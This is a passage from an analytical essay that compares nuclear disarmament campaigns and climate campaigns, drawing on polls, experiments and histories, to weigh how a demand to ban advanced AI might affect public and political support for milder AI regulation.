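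The first result was a pause in testing, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and governments set off more nuclear weapons in 1962 than in any other year. Some AI safety advocates fear that an incomplete pause in AI development would end in a similar rush. But the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, and the U.S. Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The collapse of the pause did not prevent a lasting agreement, though the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given both superpowers a strong new reason to want one.

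The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed them underground because the governments could not agree on inspections to detect them there. The treaty therefore dealt with fallout, which had alarmed the public most, but did not limit the arms race. Protest dwindled, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than it had before. The treaty was a success for people who wanted a modest measure, but a setback for those who wanted disarmament, because it removed the grievance that had brought people into the streets.

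Arms controllers gained influence during these years. In 1961 President John Kennedy created a federal agency for arms control and disarmament. *The emergence of cooperation* (2009) credits a community of American experts with a key role in creating the shared understanding on which the superpowers later based their agreements. Events other than protest also helped these experts. Eisenhower had brought more scientists into the White House after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and he wanted their advice on much besides nuclear testing.

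Moderates had a harder time in Britain, where the radical demand for unilateral disarmament divided the Labour Party, the party most likely to act on milder demands. Labour's 1960 conference voted for unilateral disarmament against the wishes of its leader, Hugh Gaitskell, who spent the next year getting the vote reversed. Labour still won the next general election, in 1964.

### The freeze

By the late 1970s several American peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, told them in December 1979 that if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too, "the great majority of the American people" would agree. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Each would keep the weapons it already had, and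 reductions could follow.

The freeze was a radical demand that its author had already moderated. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes how carefully the campaign's leaders kept it respectable. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and set up headquarters in St. Louis. They planned to win over peace groups first, then large membership organizations, then middle America, and only then to take the issue into elections.

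Supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed it. Almost a million people attended a rally in New York on June 12. That fall, ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties held referendums covering about a third of the American electorate. The freeze won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed.

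The freeze had far more organized support than a ban on AI has today. AI campaigners can cite polls showing similar levels of support, but they can't point to comparable numbers of people who have voted or marched for a ban.

President Ronald Reagan's administration treated the freeze campaign as a threat to its weapons program. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, and told them to speak against the freeze around the country. In October 1982 Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze, and in November he said "foreign agents" had helped start it. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled the movement.

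This was guilt by association on a scale no AI group has faced, and it seems to have failed with the public. Average support for the freeze was almost the same in the 1983 polls as in 1982. But the polls measured only support for the policy, so some people may have come to distrust the campaigners while still wanting a freeze.

In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The resolution halted no weapons program, and the Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar one. Three weeks after the freeze vote, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. Since the House has 435 members, at least 80 of them must have voted for both. A member of Congress who endorses a halt to AI development may likewise keep voting for programs that speed it up.

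Moderates gained influence during this period. Les Aspin and Al Gore were among the House Democrats who backed the MX after Reagan promised more flexibility in arms talks. Senators William Cohen, a Republican, and Sam Nunn, a Democrat, proposed a "build-down" as an alternative to the freeze, in which each superpower could deploy new warheads if it destroyed more old ones. Reagan added a version of this to the American negotiating position in October 1983. This is one of the clearest cases of a government adopting a moderate proposal while under pressure from a more drastic one. But the Soviet Union rejected the build-down, and the senators had helped Reagan get the MX, which suggests that a government can adopt a moderate proposal while giving up very little.

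Reagan also adopted some of the movement's language. In April 1982, shortly after Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In March 1983 he proposed a missile shield that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. An essay from the Foreign Policy Association argues that Reagan weakened the peace movement by embracing disarmament, and that people lost sight of its goal of freezing production. The superpowers never negotiated a freeze. The campaign faded after Reagan's reelection in 1984 and merged with SANE in 1987.

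### Who deserves credit for the INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, many of them in Europe. The treaty went further than a freeze by eliminating existing weapons, but it covered only one kind. Historians still disagree about how much the protests contributed to it.

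Wittner gives the campaigns a great deal of credit. His best evidence is a private remark from the fall of 1983, during protests in the United States and Western Europe. Reagan told Secretary of State George Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan didn't support the movement and had no reason to flatter it in private, so his remark is stronger evidence than a campaigner's recollection. But he was only saying what he might do if the pressure grew, and he had not yet done it.

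Knopf makes the narrower claim that pressure from the freeze made Reagan's administration start arms talks sooner and speed up work on its own proposals. The administration had wanted to put off new talks until it had modernized its nuclear forces. In an earlier statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), Knopf found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. The method is limited here because there were few such decisions to study, and because a frightening international crisis can produce both protests and talks.

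Some antinuclear campaigners credit the movement with less influence than either scholar does. NuclearBan.US, a group that supports the 2017 treaty, says that American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984, when the movement was at its height. If Knopf is right about the talks, that claim is too strong, but it is much more accurate about the weapons themselves, which the United States kept building and deploying.

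Reagan's admirers, and historians such as John Lewis Gaddis, credit his firmness for the missile treaty Gorbachev eventually accepted. In 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Moscow refused, and NATO began deploying its missiles in late 1983 despite huge demonstrations. In their view, the deployment gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain, and the eventual treaty was essentially Reagan's original offer. But Soviet negotiators responded to the deployment by walking out, and progress came only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

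Gorbachev's arrival fits the timing best, but the protesters may also have influenced him. He often met leaders of the Western disarmament movement, and said in 1988 that his thinking had "absorbed the conclusions and demands" of antiwar organizations, among others. He had reason to say this because he was courting Western opinion at the time, though Wittner notes that his advisers gave the same account. Protest therefore explains the earlier talks and Reagan's change of tone fairly well, but it explains the treaty only in combination with Gorbachev's rise to power, which no American campaign could have brought about.

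Protesters did not always notice their own influence. A writer in The Nation remembers telling a German Green Party conference about the treaty and finding many delegates confused. They had failed to stop the missiles in 1983 and did not see that their activism had helped shape the agreement to remove them. If AI campaigners have a similar effect, they may not recognize it either.

Writing the nuclear freeze proposal did not ruin Forsberg's standing with officials. President George H.W. Bush's administration later consulted her on nuclear policy. She had technical expertise and a moderate manner, so her case is better evidence about the effects of demanding a halt than about the effects of doing so confrontationally.

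### A treaty without the nuclear powers

Moderates had controlled the official path to disarmament since 1968, when countries negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China promised to pursue disarmament. Members meet every few years to review progress. *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* (Müller and Wunderlich, 2020) traces the ban campaign to the 2005 review, where the Bush administration, supported by Russia and France, refused to honor earlier commitments because another government had made them. A leading group of antinuclear doctors concluded that step-by-step disarmament had failed and looked instead to the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which sympathetic governments had negotiated without giving the great powers a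 veto.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, gradually settled on seeking a short, simple ban. Its supporters emphasized what nuclear explosions do to people rather than how the weapons affect national security. The five official nuclear powers boycotted a United Nations working group in 2013, and most stayed away from three conferences on the weapons' effects on people. Their absence strengthened the campaigners who wanted to pursue a ban without them.

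On July 7, 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that the United States, Britain and France said the "purported ban" would not eliminate a single weapon. But William Perry, a former U.S. defense secretary, called the treaty an important step. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the Nobel Peace Prize that October, so calling for a ban did not discredit it with everyone.

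allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that the nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 members and 26 further signatories by the end of November 2026. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries had joined. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which all rely on American nuclear protection, had not joined either, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference ended on December 4 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". Countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's did not attend, so the conference could not persuade them.

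### Did the ban treaty damage the older one?

Critics of the ban treaty feared that it would divide the NPT's members, draw effort away from practical steps, and give countries a more lenient treaty to retreat to. They also objected that it does not require the strictest available inspections. Müller and Wunderlich reply that the ban treaty requires its members to keep whatever inspection agreements they already have, and that its leading supporters are also staunch supporters of the NPT. SIPRI's *The NPT and the TPNW* adds that the ban treaty specifies a minimum standard for inspections, while the NPT does not.

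The record since 2017 does little to support the critics. The NPT reviews of 2022 and 2026 both ended without agreement, but so did the review of 2015, two years before the ban treaty existed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the three failures to other disputes. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, Russia blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied, and the United States and Iran could not agree in 2026 on what to say about Iran. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), also names Iran as the main cause of the 2026 failure, but thinks another dispute might have made the conference fail anyway.

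There is just as little sign that the ban made modest measures easier to achieve. In 2026, the five official nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft agreement. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired that February without a replacement. If demanding prohibition reliably made milder demands look reasonable, arms control should have made more progress over the past decade. However, hostility between the great powers may have outweighed any such effect.

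American officials did offer a milder alternative to the ban. After the 2017 vote, Christopher Ford of the National Security Council hoped that the "more thoughtful" supporters of the ban would join the United States in "genuinely effective measures". The United States later started talks on how to make the world safe enough for disarmament. Supporters of the ban saw these talks as a diversion, because they made disarmament depend on conditions that might never be met.

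Some moderate governments backed away from the nuclear weapons ban. Sweden and Switzerland had supported the campaign's humanitarian arguments and wanted stricter inspections in the treaty, but Brazil objected, and the president of the negotiations left out contested proposals to finish with broad support. Sweden and Switzerland did not join. Neither did Norway, which had funded ICAN until a conservative government took office in 2013. A campaign that rushes to secure a simple prohibition can lose allies who care about how it would work. But opponents were also pressing governments not to sign, so the weak inspections don't fully explain why these countries stayed out.

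Müller has advised German delegations and chaired the United Nations' advisory board on disarmament, so he is much closer to the arms controllers than to the protesters. He and Wunderlich think the ban need not harm the NPT, and worry more about the tone of the debate. Supporters called their opponents inhumane and racist, while opponents tried to intimidate governments that were considering signing. They also point out that ICAN can pressure parliaments, cities and banks in democracies but has almost no way to influence public opinion in Russia or China. Some opponents of an AI ban make a related objection, that China would ignore it.

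### What official criticism did to public support

An experiment on the 2017 treaty shows how criticism of a ban might affect support for the broader cause. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 Americans, some of whom read a message against joining the treaty. The messages had these effects on support for joining, as reported by Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, who reanalyzed the data and found no serious errors:

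| Message | Change in support, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Officials say enforcement and verification are too weak | -19.1 |
| Officials say the country needs its weapons for protection | -17.0 |
| A message based on the views of a social group | -10.4 |
| Officials say the treaty would undermine the NPT | -8.4 |

Among people who read no message, 72% of women and 58% of men favored joining. If the sample had equal numbers of women and men, about 65% were in favor, and the argument about enforcement would have cut that to about 46%. The argument that a ban would damage an existing, more moderate treaty had the smallest effect, which could be due to chance.

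AI campaigners' majorities will probably shrink in the same way once officials argue that a ban is unenforceable or would leave the country exposed. But none of the messages did much to change respondents' existing opposition to nuclear weapons, so people could turn against the ban and still oppose the weapons. If the same is true of AI, an attack on the Sanders-Casar bill could greatly reduce support for it while leaving support for audits mostly intact. However, the experiment did not measure support for milder arms agreements, and nobody in it tried to present those agreements as a step toward a ban.

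### How far the comparison holds

Campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but superintelligence does not exist, so campaigners against it have to persuade people of a danger that nobody has seen. However, they are not asking any country to give up a weapon it depends on. The nuclear powers rejected the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons because it would have disarmed them. In this respect, a ban on superintelligence is more like a nuclear test ban, which stops governments from taking a further step.

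Governments also owned the nuclear weapons. Kennedy could end American atmospheric tests by ordering his own officials to stop, though he needed the Senate's consent to make the promise binding. An AI ban would have to bind private companies, which can sue, lobby, move abroad and spend money on elections, as they did against Alex Bores. Weapons contractors lobbied too, but the government was their customer and could cancel its orders.

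Finally, because nuclear weapons were not a consumer product, people could vote for the freeze without giving up anything in their daily lives, except in towns that depended on weapons plants. A halt to frontier AI development would require more of voters, many of whom use AI.

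## Lessons from climate campaigns

Climate change resembles AI more than nuclear weapons do in that private companies sell oil and gas, and most voters would notice if the sales stopped. Researchers have also followed climate campaigns closely through newspaper archives and repeated polls. Three campaigns are useful here because they combined demands and tactics differently. Bill McKibben's campaign attacked a whole industry by lawful means, much as most supporters of an AI ban do. The Green New Deal was a sweeping plan put before Congress, and Just Stop Oil made a fairly narrow demand through disruptive protest.

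### Divestment and the carbon tax

In a 2012 Rolling Stone article, the writer and activist McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One". 350.org, a group he had founded, then helped students press their universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. Most climate advocates at the time wanted limits on carbon across the economy rather than a campaign against one industry. *The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017) reports that 749 institutions had joined the campaign, but the companies' share prices had barely moved.

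In a study published in 2019, Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman examined whether the campaign had changed the debate anyway. They collected about 42,000 articles on climate change that 300 newspapers printed between 2011 and 2015, then used software to map the people and issues in them as a network and score how central each one was. In scores of this kind, an issue ranks highly if it is connected to other high-ranking issues. A carbon tax could therefore become more central if reporters began discussing it alongside the main topics in climate news, even if they didn't write about it more often.

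Schifeling and Hoffman first looked for a rise in mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment. They then checked whether journalists began to discuss divestment without mentioning the activists, and finally whether the rest of the debate had changed.

Until mid-2012, conservative and liberal issues were about equally central, and the radicals were on the edge of the network. During 2013, divestment and the liberal issues came to dominate the network. Both became less central for a few quarters from late 2014, but they stayed more central than before their rise. According to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, the centrality scores of liberal issues rose by 97% on average, and the score of a carbon tax rose by 134%.

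The radical idea also changed as it spread. In The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment*, Schifeling and Hoffman describe how business publications such as The Economist and Bloomberg took up the term "stranded assets", meaning reserves that would lose their value if nobody could burn them. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England soon warned about them too. Naomi Klein's 2014 book against capitalism had much less effect on the debate. Schifeling and Hoffman suspect that nobody could translate her message into terms that mainstream institutions would use. But organization could also explain the difference, since McKibben had student groups on campuses across the country and Klein had written a book.

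A demand to ban uncontrollable AI seems easier to translate into policy than a demand to end capitalism. Anthony Aguirre proposes that companies prove they can control a system before building it, which is already close to the language of engineering standards.

The weakest part of the study is its explanation of why liberal issues rose, because it had no comparison group. Severe weather was one issue that became more central, and Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012, just as the divestment campaign was starting. President Barack Obama won reelection a week later and published a climate plan the following June. Reporters would probably have written more about carbon pollution and ways to reduce it even without McKibben's campaign.

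The scores also measure attention rather than approval. A columnist who attacks a carbon tax helps make it a central topic, and Congress has still not passed one. The best case for McKibben is that he helped get milder policies discussed, which corresponds to the bill reaching the agenda in the earlier example. The study provides no evidence on whether he made those policies more likely to pass.

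Even so, it complicates Simpson and colleagues' finding that a radical agenda did almost nothing for moderates. McKibben's demand had years to spread rather than minutes, and it may have helped moderates by changing what journalists covered rather than by making them look more reasonable.

### The Green New Deal

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced the Green New Deal as a resolution in February 2019. It called for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions, along with well-paid jobs, stronger unions and funding for higher education.

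Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019), in *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, surveyed registered voters shortly before and after the plan became famous. In late 2018, 82% had heard nothing about it. The pollsters gave them a one-paragraph description that covered clean electricity within ten years, better infrastructure and job training, and 81% supported it. Four months later, Republicans had turned against it. The table uses figures from Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?*

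| Group | Support, late 2018 | Support, spring 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Republicans | 75% | 64% |
| Conservative Republicans | 57% | 32% |
| Republicans who watch Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% |
| Other Republicans | 71% | 56% |

Support for the plan among Democrats hardly changed, and in the spring it was 96% among liberals and 88% among moderates. Among Republicans, but not Democrats, those who had heard the most about the plan liked it least. In the week before a Senate vote in March, Fox News ran more prime-time segments on the plan than CNN and MSNBC combined.

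Watching Fox can't explain the whole decline. Regular viewers made up about 35% of Republicans, so if that share was steady, nearly half of the fall in Republican support came from people who did not watch regularly. Gustafson and colleagues also concede that Fox viewers may follow politics more closely and have heard about the plan elsewhere. Some Republicans may have stopped supporting the plan because they learned what was in it.

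The 68% support for the Sanders-Casar plan in September 2026 may be just as fragile, since most respondents can't have known much about it. The plan will reach four months from its announcement in early January 2027, so support could still be falling as fast as it did in 2019.

But a plan can lose support without reducing support for milder ones. Gustafson and colleagues asked about the Green New Deal itself, so their results don't show whether Republicans also became less supportive of policies such as subsidies for solar panels.

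An experiment in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue* (McConnell, 2022) comes closer to testing this. In early 2021, McConnell asked 1,203 people in the rural West about a policy to reduce greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure. A random subset read that this policy was the Green New Deal. The name alone reduced support by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. Average support fell from 3.2 to 2.4 among Republicans. Among people who leaned toward neither party or didn't say, it fell from 4.3 to 3.6, from above the neutral point to below it. Telling people that climate change would bring wildfires and heat waves to their region did not clearly restore support.

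Few of the people McConnell contacted took part, but the comparison is still fair because the wordings were assigned at random. Her result should worry AI safety groups because the policy was the same in both versions. If opponents could persuade voters that an audit bill was "the Sanders ban", the name might reduce support for the bill even if its contents hadn't changed. The result is also mildly reassuring, since sponsors who kept the name off their bill would avoid that loss. But leaving out the name would not have won over rural Republicans, who already leaned against the policy when it had no name.

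### The Inflation Reduction Act

In August 2022 President Joe Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which devoted roughly $370 billion to energy and climate. Democrats and climate activists still argue about how much the Green New Deal influenced it.

Those who credit the Green New Deal say it turned Democrats away from taxing carbon and toward paying for clean energy and the jobs it creates. Biden's campaign plan called it a "crucial framework". He also used it to look moderate, saying in a September 2020 debate with Trump that he did not support it and preferred his own plan. This is very close to what supporters of a radical flank hope for, and it fits the Austrian experiment in which moderates gained only when they distanced themselves from radicals.

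Skeptics reply that the law relied mainly on tax credits, which Congress had used to support wind power since 1992. It left out the Green New Deal's promise of a job for everyone and tied new wind and solar leases on federal land to continued oil and gas leasing. Its final terms depended on Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia who had opposed the Green New Deal and whose vote the bill needed to pass.

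Both accounts can be right. Activists may have persuaded Democratic leaders to make climate a priority, while Manchin decided how much climate policy could pass. The activists did not win over Republicans, none of whom voted for the law. When Republicans controlled Congress and the White House in 2025, they ended many of its tax credits early.

### Just Stop Oil

Just Stop Oil, the group behind the M25 blockade, began in 2022 by asking the British government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, not to close existing oil fields. *The method behind Just Stop Oil's madness*, a Waging Nonviolence article that draws on interviews with 12 members, reports that some saw this demand as a moderate counterweight to their radical tactics. One said people would "hate the messenger, but they'll get the message".

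*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that only 16% of the British public viewed the group favorably. In a separate survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Newspaper coverage was part of the reason. In April 2022, the Guardian clearly stated the group's demand in 19 of the 27 articles that mentioned the group. By June 2023, even this left-leaning paper did so in only 2 of 34. Over two years, the Daily Mail called the group's members "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on them.

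The number of articles about oil and gas licenses rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues think the protests helped draw attention to the issue. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced plans for more than 100 new licenses on July 31, and that announcement would have drawn heavy coverage in August anyway.

To decide whether the group was counterproductive, Berglund and colleagues separate effects on public opinion from effects on policy, and effects on the demand from effects on the wider movement. This gives four results:

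| | The demand | The climate movement |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | No lasting turn against climate policy | Unclear, though most people disliked the group |
| Public policy | Labour kept its ban on new licenses | Conservatives used the group to justify harsher protest laws |

In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licenses than opposed it, but by July more opposed it, mostly because Conservative voters changed sides. By February 2025 opinion had returned to about where it was in May 2023. Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, had called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because Labour also opposed new licenses. Berglund and colleagues think voters were responding to the government rather than the protesters, since so few people knew what the protesters wanted. But the protesters may still have contributed, because even voters who didn't know Just Stop Oil's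 demand could dislike the group and distrust a policy that a minister had linked to it.

Moderates in AI safety fear this maneuver, but it failed to stop the policy. Labour won the 2024 election and went ahead with its ban on new licenses. Just Stop Oil announced the end of its disruptive protests in March 2025 and claimed victory. Berglund and colleagues, two of whom had belonged to other civil disobedience groups, say it is impossible to know whether Labour would have taken a different position without the protests.

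The activists themselves faced serious legal consequences. The Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil when it defended new protest laws, which the police used mainly against the group. Before the group's first protest, 63% of the public already favored outlawing tactics such as blocking roads. In July 2024, a judge sentenced five members to four or five years in prison for using a Zoom call to plan disruption of the M25 motorway. The Court of Appeal later cut the longest sentence, co-founder Roger Hallam's, to four years. According to The Journal (2025), 15 members were in prison when the campaign ended.

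AI campaigners who rely on petitions and bills do not risk these penalties, but a major party would find their demand harder to adopt than an end to new licenses.

### Who divided the parties

Most of the partisan division over climate is older than any of these campaigns, though climate is often cited as a warning that activists can tie an issue to one party. In 1989, oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to fight emissions limits. Sociologists whose work McConnell reviews have traced how companies, foundations and lobbying groups spread misinformation about climate change.

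Stronger evidence comes from the failure of a moderate policy, cap and trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to pollute. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, campaigned on it in 2008, and large companies helped environmental groups design a version for Congress. The House passed a bill in 2009 with only eight Republican votes, and the Senate never voted on it. The political scientist Theda Skocpol writes in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that by January 2011 the House had dozens of Republicans who would not bargain over any major Democratic priority. That was 18 months before McKibben's article and eight years before the Green New Deal.

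Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) recounts that Skocpol blamed environmental groups for the defeat, saying they had bargained with companies in Washington without building enough support around the country. Holly Elmore makes the same complaint about AI safety's "inside game". The magazine also notes that Republican and Democratic legislators had moved much further apart on environmental spending than their voters had. A partisan split can begin in Congress, so polls showing that most Republicans still want AI regulation offer limited protection to an audit bill.

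*Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries* (Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan, 2024) found that parties' voters had also moved apart on climate in other English-speaking countries and much of Western Europe. An American resolution from 2019 can't be the main cause of the divergence there.

In The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula question how much industry misinformation explains climate skepticism. Their own research linked skepticism to news coverage that featured Democratic politicians, which may have worked as a party cue. If they are right, the messenger can divide the parties even when the policy is mild. Al Gore, for example, became a Democratic face of climate change without calling for a ban on oil.

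The Green New Deal was therefore a radical demand that arrived after the parties had already split, when a hostile television channel was ready to cover it. It probably deepened the division but did not create it. Republicans and Democrats, by contrast, still largely agree about regulating AI. A ban sponsored only by the left could destroy more bipartisan support than the Green New Deal could, but its opponents would also have less existing hostility to exploit. The history of cap and trade suggests that AI safety groups can't protect that agreement just by keeping their demands modest. They would also need Republicans who keep defending those demands after Democrats take them up.
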